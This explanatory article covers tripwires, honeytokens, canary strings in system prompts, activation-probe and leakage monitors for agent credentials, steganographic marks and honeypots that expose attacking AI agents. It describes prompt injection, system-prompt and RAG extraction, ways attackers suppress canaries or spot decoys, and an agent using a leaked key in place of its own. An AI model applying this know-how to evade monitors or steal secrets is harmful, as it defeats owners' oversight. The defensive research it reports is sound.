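# Tripwires and canaries for detecting misuse and stolen weights in deployed AI systems

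## What a tripwire is and what it detects

In computer security, a tripwire is a mechanism that records an event and raises an alert when a predefined condition is met. Companies that run large AI models use tripwires to detect misuse of their services, leaks of confidential data and theft of model weights. Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the owner's involvement. Most of the techniques come from ordinary network defence and are older than large AI models.

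A break-in at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, shows how a simple tripwire works. On Saturday 26 April 2025 an intruder exploited a flaw in an automated workflow on GitHub, where the company keeps its code, and stole a set of passwords and access keys. The intruder then ran a scanning tool to find out which keys worked. One was a fake that Grafana's staff had planted, along with thousands of others, according to Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025). No employee or program had any reason to use it, so the scanner's test call to Amazon's cloud service set off an alert. Each repository had its own fake key, so the alert also showed where the intruder had got in. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) reports that teams contained the intrusion within minutes. The company's post-incident review found no altered code and no exposed customer data.

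In security engineering, a canary is a planted item that has no legitimate use, so its appearance or use signals a leak or an intrusion. A canary made of data, such as a fake password, key or record, is called a honeytoken.

### Five parts

Every tripwire has a condition, a sensor, a record, an alert and a response.

Grafana's tripwire was set to fire on any call to Amazon with the planted key. It would not have fired if the intruder had copied the key but never tried it.

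The sensor was the activity log of the Amazon account behind the key. An outside firm, Thinkst, monitored the log for Grafana. It helps to keep the sensor somewhere the intruder is unlikely to reach, because if the monitoring fails or the intruder takes control of it, the defender stops detecting intrusions without knowing it.

The record held the time, the caller's network address and a reminder text that staff had attached to the key when they made it, stating the key's owner and location. An alert can include a location because of that text, since the key itself is only a string of characters. The network address is less dependable because a VPN hides the real one.

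The alert went to a chat channel that the security team reads. Alert delays vary. According to Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, alerts for fake Amazon keys from Thinkst's hosted service take 2 to 30 minutes to arrive because they first pass through Amazon's own logs.

Staff responded by disabling the affected workflows, replacing the exposed credentials, pausing all deployments and searching every repository for leftover secrets. The condition and the sensor are the clever parts of a tripwire, but the outcome in the Grafana case depended at least as much on a well-written reminder text and on the chance that engineers in some time zone were awake on a weekend.

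### Honeytokens and honeywords

Augusto Paes de Barros proposed the word "honeytoken" in February 2003, on a mailing list about intrusion detection. Defenders already used honeypots, decoy systems that let them observe whoever made contact. He asked why the decoy had to be a machine when it could be an account or a document, and suggested the new word for information that should never move across a network. Lance Spitzner of the Honeynet Project, which used honeypots to study attackers, replied the same day. He suggested a document with a title like "payroll" that contains a long unique tracking number, and a detector that searches network traffic for that number (Spitzner, 2003).

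Spitzner developed the idea that July in *Honeytokens* (2003), an essay on Symantec's site. Its best-known example is a fake medical record in a hospital database for a patient named John F. Kennedy. A hospital may have hundreds of authorised staff and millions of records, which makes rules about who may open which record unmanageable, but nobody has a reason to open the record of a patient who does not exist. Another example is a fake email in each executive's mailbox, each with a different login for a fake finance server, so that the login an intruder tries shows which mailbox they have been reading. Grafana's per-repository keys work the same way. Spitzner did not claim that any of this was new, and mentioned map-makers who added fictitious towns to catch competitors copying their maps. He also cautioned that an employee who opens a honeytoken may merely be confused, so intent needs separate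 evidence.

Ten years later, Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, applied the idea to stolen password files and calculated the chance of detection. A well-run site stores hashes of passwords, which are the outputs of a function that is hard to reverse. A thief who copies the file can still guess passwords offline until the hashes match, then log in as the user undetected. Juels and Rivest proposed storing k hashes for each user, one from the real password and the rest from false ones, called honeywords. They recommended k = 20. A separate, hardened server called the honeychecker stores only the position of each user's real password in the list. When somebody logs in with the password in position j, the main system sends j to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm if the position is wrong.

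A thief who has cracked all 20 entries must choose one to log in with. In the ideal case, where the false passwords look exactly as plausible as the real one, the thief picks correctly with probability 1/k, or 5%, and trips the alarm with probability (k − 1)/k, or 95%. Juels and Rivest call a method of making honeywords ε-flat if ε is the highest success rate any attacker can reach, so an attacker who tries is caught with probability at least 1 − ε. They argue that even a 25% chance of detection could be enough to expose someone who systematically exploits a stolen file. If that chance applies independently to each account, a thief who tries ten accounts escapes notice with probability 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6%. The honeychecker is a poor target because a thief who breaks into it alone gets a list of positions and no passwords.

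In AI research, a "canary string" is usually a unique code that benchmark makers put in their test data so that developers can filter that data out of training. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* traces the practice to the BIG-bench benchmark of 2022. In software engineering, a "canary release" is a new version that goes to a small share of users first. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) uses "tripwire" in a policy sense, for an AI capability that would make strong safeguards necessary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists such capability thresholds in nine of twelve companies' policies.

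### Planted items and patterns

There are two kinds of tripwire. Planted tripwires, such as fake keys, fake patients and honeywords, rely on an item with no legitimate use. Pattern tripwires score ordinary activity by how closely it resembles known abuse. Examples include a classifier that checks conversations for signs of weapons work and a rule limiting how much data can leave a server in an hour.

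Planted tripwires give few false alarms because defenders choose items that honest users have little reason to touch. Spitzner's February 2003 post *HoneyTokens* compares 5,000 alerts a day from conventional detection with perhaps 5 or 10 from a honeypot in the same environment. Those figures are illustrative, and he reported no measurements behind them, but the reasoning holds when the item is useless to everyone honest. Often it is only almost useless. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* says canaries produce few false positives, but only "when placed properly". Zeltser rates planted web links as the kind most prone to false alarms, since people click on them and indexing software fetches them. At Grafana, a handful of employees set off tokens while looking around before the company had announced the programme. Announcing it reduced false alarms but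 risked warning a dishonest insider.

A planted tripwire raises few alerts, but it also detects only what touches it. Grafana was attacked again a year later. Attackers stole credentials on 11 May 2026, and the company replaced the ones it believed exposed but missed one. On 14 May somebody used that credential to start copying the company's repositories, and eventually took all of them. The security team learned of it on the morning of 16 May, from a ransom demand. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) mentions no canary alert. One likely reason is that the attackers wanted the code, while the fake keys Grafana had described in 2025 were in GitHub's store of secrets, which a copy of the code does not include. A fake key also triggers an alert only when somebody tries to use it.

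Attackers can also avoid decoys on purpose. A press article that Information Security News circulated in 2003 quotes the hacker Adrian Lamo, who called honeytokens "old-school security". Lamo said he went only after information he knew other people often looked up, and ran credit checks to see whether Social Security numbers were real. Spitzner replied that the credit check should make no difference, because the alarm should ring regardless. Going only after frequently consulted information would still help an attacker avoid honeytokens, because a record that many people consult for good reasons cannot serve as one.

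Some decoys look fake. In *PHANTOM*, Weinberg (2026) generated 32 fake credentials from generic templates and 32 that imitated the names and habits of a particular organisation, then tested both sets with three simulated scanners. The average chance of detection was 39% for the generic credentials and 13% for the tailored ones. Weinberg wrote the scanners, and the paper's "human acceptance" score comes from a formula with no people involved, so the result is better evidence that tailoring makes decoys harder to detect than of how much harder.

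A pattern tripwire can detect activity that never touches a decoy, including activity by a paying customer who never breaks into anything. But it has to distinguish misuse from legitimate activity that looks much the same. For example, a toxicology student and a would-be poisoner may type the same question. The 2003 article likened conventional intrusion detectors to car alarms, which go off so often that administrators start to ignore them. False alarms from AI classifiers also affect customers. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that running the company's classifiers against dangerous requests included handling complaints about false positives and deciding on customers' requests for exemption.

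### Measuring the errors

Four measures describe how well a tripwire performs. Suppose a provider monitors 10,000 conversations, 100 of them truly harmful (the counts are invented).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful events that the tripwire flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged events that are harmful, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. A tripwire with high recall and a low false-positive rate can therefore still produce mostly false alarms, and the share of false alarms rises as abuse gets rarer.

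Planted tripwires usually have high precision. Their recall is harder to measure, because nobody can count the intrusions that never touched a tripwire. Juels and Rivest could calculate a detection rate for honeywords, however, because the design forces anyone who uses a stolen password file to choose between real and false passwords.

### Three things to detect

**Misuse through the provider's own service.** A customer may ask a model for help with a crime, perhaps using a jailbreak, an input designed to get around the model's safeguards. The provider is well placed to detect this because it has the prompts and responses, the account and payment details, and the timing of requests, and it can examine the model's internal states while the model answers. The hard part is judging whether the activity is misuse, especially when each request looks harmless alone. For example, a customer may be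 practicing distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, but a single query from such a campaign may resemble any other customer's. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported a September 2026 warning from three US agencies that six China-based AI firms had used distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale.

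Sometimes the requests are unremarkable, but the person making them is not authorized to use the model. In April 2026, Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described a group that had been using Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview without authorization since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Bloomberg's sources said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, so a classifier looking for attacks might have had nothing to flag.

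A tripwire can detect leaked data, such as a confidential document or a private test set. The defender often doesn't see the data leave, but later finds a planted item where it should not be. *AgentFairBench* (2026), for instance, publishes a marker string in its public repository and attaches the same string to every item of an unpublished test set. If a model reproduces the string although its developers never had access to the repository, the benchmark treats this as a sign that the private set has leaked.

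To detect theft or unauthorised use of weights that are still on its own machines, the owner can log who opens the files and measure how much data flows out. Karnofsky described limits on outbound bandwidth as a large focus of Anthropic's security work. ProtoThema's *No one is safe*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported on 5 December 2026 that assessors had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. Companies at that level can withstand conventional attacks but remain exposed to espionage by technically advanced states. The Financial Times reported no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*.

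Once a thief runs the weights elsewhere, the provider can no longer classify prompts, suspend the account or search the logs. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) pointed out that anyone with the weights could also undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Developers who publish their weights face much the same difficulty. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. These developers at least know that their weights are out, while a company that has been robbed may have to learn it from a beacon, a message that a doctored model file sends to its owner when somebody loads it, or from the answers of a suspect model that it manages to question.

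## Canary strings and decoy credentials in prompts and documents

A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that customers do not see. The prompt may contain business rules, descriptions of internal tools or wording that competitors would like to copy, and customers can sometimes get the model to repeat it. The simplest tripwire against this is a canary string, a run of random characters that the developer adds to the prompt and that should not appear in any legitimate answer.

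Rebuff, an open-source security tool, popularised canary strings in prompts in 2023, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). It generates a random string, by default eight hexadecimal characters, and writes it above the developer's instructions. It keeps a copy, sends the prompt to the model, and searches the reply for the string before the customer receives it. If it finds the string, it can withhold the reply and raise an alert. Eight hexadecimal characters can form about 4.3 billion strings, so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A similar tool, Vigil, uses 16 characters and makes a new string for every conversation, so a match can be traced to one session.

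### What a match proves

LangChain's *Agent Architecture*, an early guide to the method, describes a canary match only as a possible sign of prompt injection, meaning text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. pytector, a Python library, treats any match as proof that the system prompt leaked. An example from LangChain shows why that is too strong. The canary is 55e8813b, and the model's entire reply is a one-line database command that includes it. The check correctly flags the reply, but the reply contains no other part of the prompt.

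A match on a canary string proves that the string left its context, but staff have to read that reply and the ones before it to find out what else leaked. The match also doesn't identify who caused the leak. The account holder may have asked for the prompt, or a third party may have hidden the request in a web page or email that the model read. A model can also repeat its instructions by mistake when nobody is attacking it.

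The absence of a match is much weaker evidence. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) tested Rebuff and Vigil with 11,000 prompts, 1,000 in each of 11 classes, that reliably made an application running GPT-3.5 Turbo reveal its instructions. Vigil's canary check caught none of them, and Rebuff's caught at most 1% of any class, because the model recited its instructions without the canary. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model did not treat the string as part of the instructions, and that the punctuation around Vigil's string resembled code comment markers. Moving Vigil's canary into the middle of the instructions made no difference.

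Adding a sentence to Rebuff's prompt, telling the model that the canary was a secret to include only if somebody asked for its instructions, greatly improved detection. The check then caught between 41% and 94% of each class, or 72% on average. But this makes detection depend on the model obeying an instruction while somebody is trying to make it disobey. The rates probably do not carry over to current models, because already in 2025 the same prompts worked only about 2% of the time on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

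An exact search also fails when a leak changes the characters, since a translation, summary or encoded copy can carry everything in the prompt without containing the string. It can miss partial leaks too, because the copied passage may not include the canary, or the attacker may extract the text over many turns. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that many defences judge each message alone, which limits their ability to detect an attack spread across a conversation.

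An alternative is to compare each reply with the full system prompt, which catches word-for-word leaks that omit the canary but takes more computation and still misses transformed text. Another is to use a canary other than a random string. *ContextLeak* (2025), which uses canaries to measure leakage, tries rare words and false facts, such as the statement that the sun rises in the west, as well as random hexadecimal strings. A false fact could survive rewording, but a detector would then have to judge meaning and would lose the near-certainty that random strings provide.

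### Retrieved passages and streamed replies

Many applications search a private document collection for passages relevant to a customer's question and paste them into the prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker can query such an application to copy the collection passage by passage. Comparing replies with the source text does little to detect this, because legitimate answers draw on the same passages. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes inserting random strings into the passages as the application assembles the prompt, which leaves the stored documents unchanged.

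Most services stream a reply to the customer as the model produces it, in tokens (words or fragments of words). A canary usually takes up several tokens, so software that checks the reply in separate pieces can miss a canary that straddles two of them. Xie and colleagues collect the output in buffers at least as long as the longest canary and search each buffer joined to the one before it. Suppose a buffer holds eight tokens and a six-token canary occupies positions 6 to 11. The first buffer (1 to 8) and the second (9 to 16) each contain only part of the canary, so the software finds it by searching the two together. It releases the first buffer only after this search, so it can stop the reply before any of the canary reaches the customer. This delays the text by one buffer.

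This simple check detected 98.2% of ordinary extraction attempts. That is far better than the results for Vigil and Rebuff, perhaps because an attacker who wants whole passages copied exactly tends to get the canaries too. When attackers knew about the canaries and tried to keep them out of the reply or disguise them, detection fell to 51.8% in one set of tests and 23.4% in another.

Xie and colleagues responded by running the model a second time, in parallel, on the same question with an added instruction to print the canaries. For an ordinary question, the second run prints them. If the customer's message contains instructions that suppress or disguise canaries, those instructions also interfere with the second run, and the system raises an alarm because the canaries are missing. With this addition, the system detected 94.1% of one kind of informed attack and 95.6% of the other. It needed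 about 1.9 times the computation of an undefended service, but replies took hardly any longer.

False alarms were rare, occurring on 0.08% to 0.15% of harmless questions, but a hypothetical service receiving a million harmless questions a day would still interrupt 800 to 1,500 replies. One attack with up to 1,500 attempts recovered 97% of the passages in a medical collection without the defence and 1.6% with it. The researchers designed the informed attacks themselves, so a determined outsider might do better. They aimed only to stop wholesale copying, and someone who wants a single fact from the collection can often just ask for it.

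### Decoys in an agent's context

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a browser, a database or an email account, and these tools give developers new places to put canaries. *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes fake tools, which the developer adds to the agent's list although no legitimate task needs them. If the agent calls one, a detector treats the call as certain evidence that somebody planted instructions in the material the agent read. It gives slightly less weight to input that only mentions a fake tool's name. I think "certain" is too strong, since a model that chooses tools badly might call one by accident.

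Thinkst's *one for all the models out there* (2026) describes a decoy entry for the configuration file where many agents look up their tools. The owner adds the entry and chooses what triggers an alert. Alerting on any connection to the fake tool gives early warning that an agent is working in a repository where no agent should be. Teams that already use such files can limit alerts to attempts by an agent, or the person running it, to obtain the fake tool's credentials.

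Real credentials are a harder problem because an agent may hold working passwords and keys in the same context as web pages and emails from strangers. Hidden instructions in one of those pages can make the agent hand over a key. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) describes a prototype with three monitors for this situation.

The first monitor plants honeytokens, which are fake credentials in the same format as real ones. For each format, the researchers counted how often each character followed another in a set of credentials, added random noise to the counts to limit the influence of any single credential, and generated fakes from the noisy counts. A text detector then searches the agent's replies for the fakes, using an alert threshold that conformal calibration derives from harmless examples.

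The second is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states while the model runs. The probe can raise an alarm before the first word of the reply, whereas a text filter has to wait for the reply and can miss a credential that the model has encoded. Chauhan and Revankar read the last positions before the reply because they come after both the credential and any malicious request. Each position in these models can draw only on earlier positions, so the internal state at a credential near the top cannot reflect a request further down. At each of eight late layers, the probe measures how far the state lies from its average over 500 harmless prompts. The distance is the square root of the sum, over all features, of (z − μ)²/(σ² + 0.001), where z is the feature's observed value and μ and σ² are its mean and variance over the harmless prompts. A network with 9,473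 parameters converts the eight distances into a classification.

The third monitor keeps a running leakage score to catch attackers who extract a secret a little at a time. After each turn, a separate model estimates the reply's leakage by trying to pick the true secret context out of 17 candidates, so the score for one turn cannot exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. The system adds up the scores, edits replies once the total reaches 90% of a set budget, and blocks them at 100%. With the researchers' budget of 10 bits, it cannot act before the third turn, because two turns yield at most 8.2 bits, less than the 9 needed to trigger editing.

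### How well the three monitors worked

Chauhan and Revankar ran the components that need internal access on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: two versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They took single-message attacks from public benchmarks and measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts that resembled the same tasks, including legitimate requests to use tools. The table gives their results for the probe and four text-based detectors on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

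| Detector | AUROC | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text match | 0.73 | 0.51 | 8% |
| Approximate text match | 0.80 | 0.62 | 11% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.90 | 0.79 | 9% |
| LlamaGuard (a safety classifier) | 0.85 | 0.73 | 18% |
| Activation probe | 0.998 | 0.990 | 1.5% |

The probe's lead is very large, but the researchers warn against taking it at face value. They knew where the credentials were in each prompt and chose the reading positions accordingly. They call the figures controlled-lab results and write that scores this high need independent replication and careful checks for test material leaking into training.

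On a mixture of the public benchmarks, the search for planted credentials alone caught only 30% of attacks, with no false alarms. It had caught every attack in a small set of scenarios built to test it, but many attacks in the mixture never put a fake credential in the reply in readable form. The probe alone caught 88%. All the monitors together caught 94%, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%, slightly above the probe's own because any of them can raise the alarm. Customers who rent a model through an API usually cannot read its internal states, but they could use the version without the probe, which caught 71% with a false-positive rate of 0.8%.

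The researchers tested slow leaks separately, on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract a small part of a secret. The running score detected 45 of the 50, LlamaGuard, which judged each turn alone, detected six, and the honeytoken check detected three. In the five conversations that the running score missed, the attempts came early and the conversation ended before the total reached the threshold. Even if these conversations were typical of real attacks, there are so few that the 90% detection rate is uncertain by several points either way. The monitor blocked nothing wrongly, but this is weak evidence about long, innocent sessions because every conversation contained extraction attempts.

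Two other gaps seem more serious to me than the small sample. The prototype monitors what the agent writes in ordinary language but not the structured requests it sends to tools, which is where agents mostly use credentials. The leakage score also covers one conversation at a time, so a deployed version would have to carry the total across sessions.

### The odds of touching a decoy

Chauhan and Revankar give a simple formula for how much protection planted credentials offer. Suppose the context contains m real credentials and k fakes, and an attacker who cannot tell them apart takes one at random. The attacker takes a fake with probability k/(m + k). If the detector misses a leaked fake with probability β, it catches one with probability 1 − β. Multiplying the two gives

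P(detection) = k/(m + k) × (1 − β).

With one real credential, four fakes and a miss rate of 5%, the chance of detecting an attacker who steals one credential at random is 4/5 × 0.95 = 0.76, or 76%. In 20% of cases the attacker takes the real credential, which doesn't trigger the honeytoken check. In the remaining 4% the detector misses the theft of a fake, but the fake is worthless.

Each additional fake helps less than the one before. Nine fakes would raise the figure to 85.5% and 19 to about 90%, but no number can raise it above 95%, the detector's own success rate. With 19 fakes and a detector that never misses, the formula gives 95%, which is Juels and Rivest's result for one real password among 19 honeywords. An attacker who takes every credential at once is much more likely to set off the alarm, since the detector would have to miss all the fakes. The misses may not be independent,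 though, because whatever disguises one fake in a reply probably disguises the rest.

This detection rate assumes that the attacker chooses a key at random. If a note beside one key identifies it as the key to the production database, the attacker takes that key and never touches a fake. The first factor then falls from 0.8 to zero, which makes the detection rate zero however many fakes there are. Even an attacker who recognises the real key only half the time, and guesses otherwise, faces a 38% chance of detection instead of 76%.

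Chauhan and Revankar treat such clues as a deployment error, outside what the formula covers. They may be hard to avoid, because something has to tell the agent which credential to use for which service. The prototype stores the real credentials in a separate list that the tool software reads, so no text visible to the model has to label one as real. Keeping real credentials out of the context is better still. Then m is zero, the formula gives 95% at the same miss rate, and the attacker finds nothing worth stealing. Where that is possible, it looks like a better use of effort than writing more decoys.

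Attackers can also recognise a fake credential because it looks wrong. Chauhan and Revankar focus on the characters of the secret itself, while Weinberg's PHANTOM tailors the text around the secret to the organisation. It starts from a profile of the organisation that includes its domain, services, databases and cloud region, and puts those names into every field, so that a payment company's fake key appears to belong to one of its own payment services.

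Weinberg scored the fakes for believability on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tailored ones averaged 0.778 against 0.576 for generic ones. Both kinds scored nearly the same for correct format. Most of the gain came from how well the fakes fitted the organisation, where tailored ones averaged 0.705 and generic ones 0.396. The comparison is partly circular, because the scoring program gives higher scores to fakes that contain the organisation's own names, and PHANTOM works by inserting those names. Tailoring is still sensible, since a generic username is an obvious sign of a fake. Neither kind of fake helps if the agent's instructions reveal which credential works.

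### Marked documents that reach an AI service

Confidential text can also end up in an outside AI service. In 2023, Samsung employees pasted proprietary source code into ChatGPT. Some malware now sends stolen files to a cloud-hosted model to identify the valuable ones. An ordinary document beacon is little use in either case, because AI services generally extract the plain text and discard the active content that sends the beacon's message.

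In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) put the mark in the text itself. Steganography means hiding one message inside another. Their software uses a standard cryptographic function to combine a file's identifier with the organisation's secret key, and keeps 16 bytes of the result. It adds two bytes to record the length, so the mark is 18 bytes long.

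The software can hide the mark in four ways. It can replace ordinary spaces with any of four lookalike space characters, each encoding two bits, so the full mark takes 72 spaces. It can insert invisible zero-width characters between letters. It can swap Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones, encoding one bit per suitable letter. Or it can have GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, write a new document whose word choices encode the mark, which a decoder with the same model can read back.

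Raz and colleagues mark existing documents with a combination of the first three methods. A marked working document is not strictly a canary, because staff have good reasons to use it and may have approval to send it to an AI service. To make decoys, the researchers generate text with GPT-2, then add zero-width characters and look-alike letters.

A filter checks the text before it reaches the AI model, either at the AI company's intake or in a proxy through which an organisation routes its staff's requests. The filter extracts anything that could be a mark and looks it up in a register of valid marks, without needing copies of the organisation's files or analysing what the text is about. If the marks are instead longer and digitally signed, the AI company needs only the organisation's public key to check them.

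Raz and colleagues put 100 documents per method through simulated handling and counted how often the decoder recovered the mark.

| Method | Copying and reflowing | Routine clean-up | Deliberate removal | AI paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted spaces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Zero-width characters | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Look-alike letters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Generated text | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |
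| Combination for existing documents | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Combination for generated decoys | 99% | 99% | 97% | 0% |

The paper's abstract claims that all methods allow full recovery after routine clean-up, but the results for substituted spaces and zero-width characters contradict this. The mark in an individual file was nearly always either fully recovered or completely lost, so repeating it by the same method adds little protection against clean-up. Combining different methods does add protection, but only if the methods are compatible. Adding substituted spaces to the generated decoys cut recovery after deliberate removal from 97% to zero, because stripping out the spaces damaged the exact wording that the GPT-2 decoder needs.

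Paraphrasing defeated every method. Raz and colleagues argue that rewriting every stolen file would take a thief time and might destroy the details that make the files valuable, such as passwords and configuration settings. That is plausible for a hurried ransomware attack, but less so for a spy who wants only the gist of a memo.

False alarms should almost never occur. The researchers ran the four decoders on 100 unmarked documents under both versions of the scheme, and none of the 800 attempts produced a valid mark. That test is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few in a thousand, but the calculated rate is far lower. Even with ten million marks registered, the probability that a random 16-byte string matches one of them is about 3 in 10³². Decoding the three character-based marks takes less than a millisecond per request, and the generated-text mark takes between 0.2 and 0.5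 seconds.

The researchers also ran a prototype of AI-driven ransomware on an isolated machine with 288 files, ten of which looked sensitive. Two files carried marks. With no defence, the program finished its attack, including encryption and a ransom note, in about three minutes. The researchers then tested the proxy once with each combination of marks. It detected a marked file when the program submitted it for analysis, after 63 seconds in one run and 113 in the other, and refused all further requests. The program encrypted nothing in either run.

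Detection depended heavily on which files were marked. The ransomware picked ten files by name, and the generated decoys had names that suggested passwords or cryptocurrency. If it had picked ten of the 288 files at random, it would have had only about a 7% chance of including a marked one. Detection was also easier because the ransomware sent its text through the proxy unaltered. An organisation can install such a proxy for requests from its own network. If a thief uploads the files from somewhere else, only a filter at the AI company can catch them, and if the thief runs a model locally, the files don't pass through any filter.

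## Decoy systems that expose attacking AI agents

A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake server or database, kept separate from real systems, unlike planted keys and marked documents, which sit inside them. The intruder in a honeypot may now be an AI agent. An agent repeatedly sends a command, reads the reply and chooses its next command, so the decoy's operator writes much of what the agent reads.

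The defender exposes something that looks worth attacking, such as a remote login with a weak password. The agent reads the welcome message, files and error messages that the decoy returns. Software records every request, and the defender decides which ones raise an alert. On a company's internal network, any contact may justify an alert. On the public internet, where automated scanners try every address, the defender needs a stricter condition, for example the use of a password that appears only in one of the decoy's files.

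### Telling an agent from a person or a script

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up decoy servers at ten internet addresses. In the login banner, in files and in the output of common commands, they hid messages asking any language model that read them to run a harmless, made-up command. A script working through a fixed list does not act on such a message. A person could, but would need several seconds to read and type, while the researchers' own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds. Most ordinary scripts were just as fast, so the researchers looked for visitors that both obeyed the message and answered quickly.

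In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents. The true number of agents may be lower, because one of the visitors that obeyed would often pause for more than ten seconds, which suggests a person.

That count dates from early 2025, so it doesn't reflect current attacks. Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026) mentions dozens of AI-assisted attacks that the company has investigated since May 2026. In the retailer's case, a change in the attackers' style revealed that they were using AI. On one day they typed commands with spelling mistakes, and on the next they submitted long, error-free scripts with labelled sections and comments that read like a model's reasoning.

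Hidden messages have also become less effective. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) placed a published message of this kind on a decoy and had five recent models attack it. No model gave its real name in any of the 30 runs. The researchers could judge the agent's suspicions in 21 runs. In all 21, the agent identified the message as an attempt to manipulate it, and in 12 it also called the machine a honeypot or trap.

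Ordinary behaviour can identify an agent without any message. *Stinging the Swarm* (2026) analysed 2,400 sessions in which agents attacked a decoy industrial controller. Every agent read data before it changed anything, and about nine in ten of the changes used the same value. All the sessions came from one team of testers, so the pattern may reflect that team's setup more than agents in general.

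A decoy reveals more if the agent stays longer. *Honeyval* (2026) found that honeypots with replies written by a language model held attacking agents about 2.6 times as long as simple rule-based ones, and that agents recognised them less often. But attackers can prepare their agents to recognise honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an agent identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the usual clues, and 19% without them.

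### Bait beside the path and bait on it

An agent may have no reason to touch a decoy if something better is within reach. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested this with a small web service that held made-up records. Exporting the records required a key, and a debugging page leaked the real one. The four studies used small models (4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters) run on the researcher's own machine, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models a serious attacker could use.

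In the first study, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside the leak, including a backup file with a fake key and an outdated internal interface. The 9.7-billion-parameter model ignored them all. It read the real key on the debugging page and exported the records with six requests in about a minute. It did the same when the decoy interface was set to trap visitors in endless pages of results. In a third session, with no decoys, the model found the key but requested the wrong addresses until its time ran out. Each setting was tested in only one session, so the study shows that an agent can bypass decoys of this kind, but not how often.

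In the second study, Ghifiardi moved the bait to where the leak had been. The 4-billion-parameter model attacked the service 60 times, 20 times under each of three conditions.

| Condition | What the debugging page returned | Sessions with records exported | Sessions with the attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening | "Not found" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
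| Hardening plus deception | A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak stopped every export, so the fake key could not reduce exports further. If the defence had no effect, all 20 matched pairs of sessions would differ in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about two in a million. However, with zero successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 16%. The model also started with information about which pages to try, so the study tested its ability to exploit a known weakness, not to find one.

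The service detected the agent by its use of the fake key, then blocked that client for 15 minutes. In the one session without a block, the model read the fake key but submitted a different, unrecognised one. The hardened service had no alert, so it could not have blocked anyone. A rule that flagged requests for the missing debugging page might have detected many of the same sessions, though on weaker evidence, but Ghifiardi did not test one.

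The third study measured the speed of the response on Google's cloud. A script logged in to a decoy built with OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot program. The attacking client already held a valid key, so only the alert could stop it. The service refused the attacking client's next export request at most 303 milliseconds after the login began, and a separate legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. An earlier version took at most 266 milliseconds. Each figure comes from a single measurement. The service also rejected forged and replayed alerts, since an intruder who could fake an alert could cut off legitimate clients.

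In the fourth study, Ghifiardi ran four engagements in which groups of attacking agents shared the service with one legitimate agent. One engagement used scripts and three used the small models. In one engagement with the larger model, the service cut off three of five attackers between 39 and 59 seconds after giving them the fake key. It refused their 58 later requests without affecting the other agents. No attacker exported real records in any engagement, but the defence was only partly responsible. In the engagement described above, all 90 export requests went to an address that did not exist, and in another the agents ran out of time after about five turns each.

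### When honest users are agents too

In one engagement of the fourth study, the legitimate agent ran on the 4-billion-parameter model and had the correct key in its instructions. It still opened the debugging page, used the apparently leaked key instead of its own, and lost its access. In an engagement with the larger model, the legitimate agent saw the fake key but did not use it.

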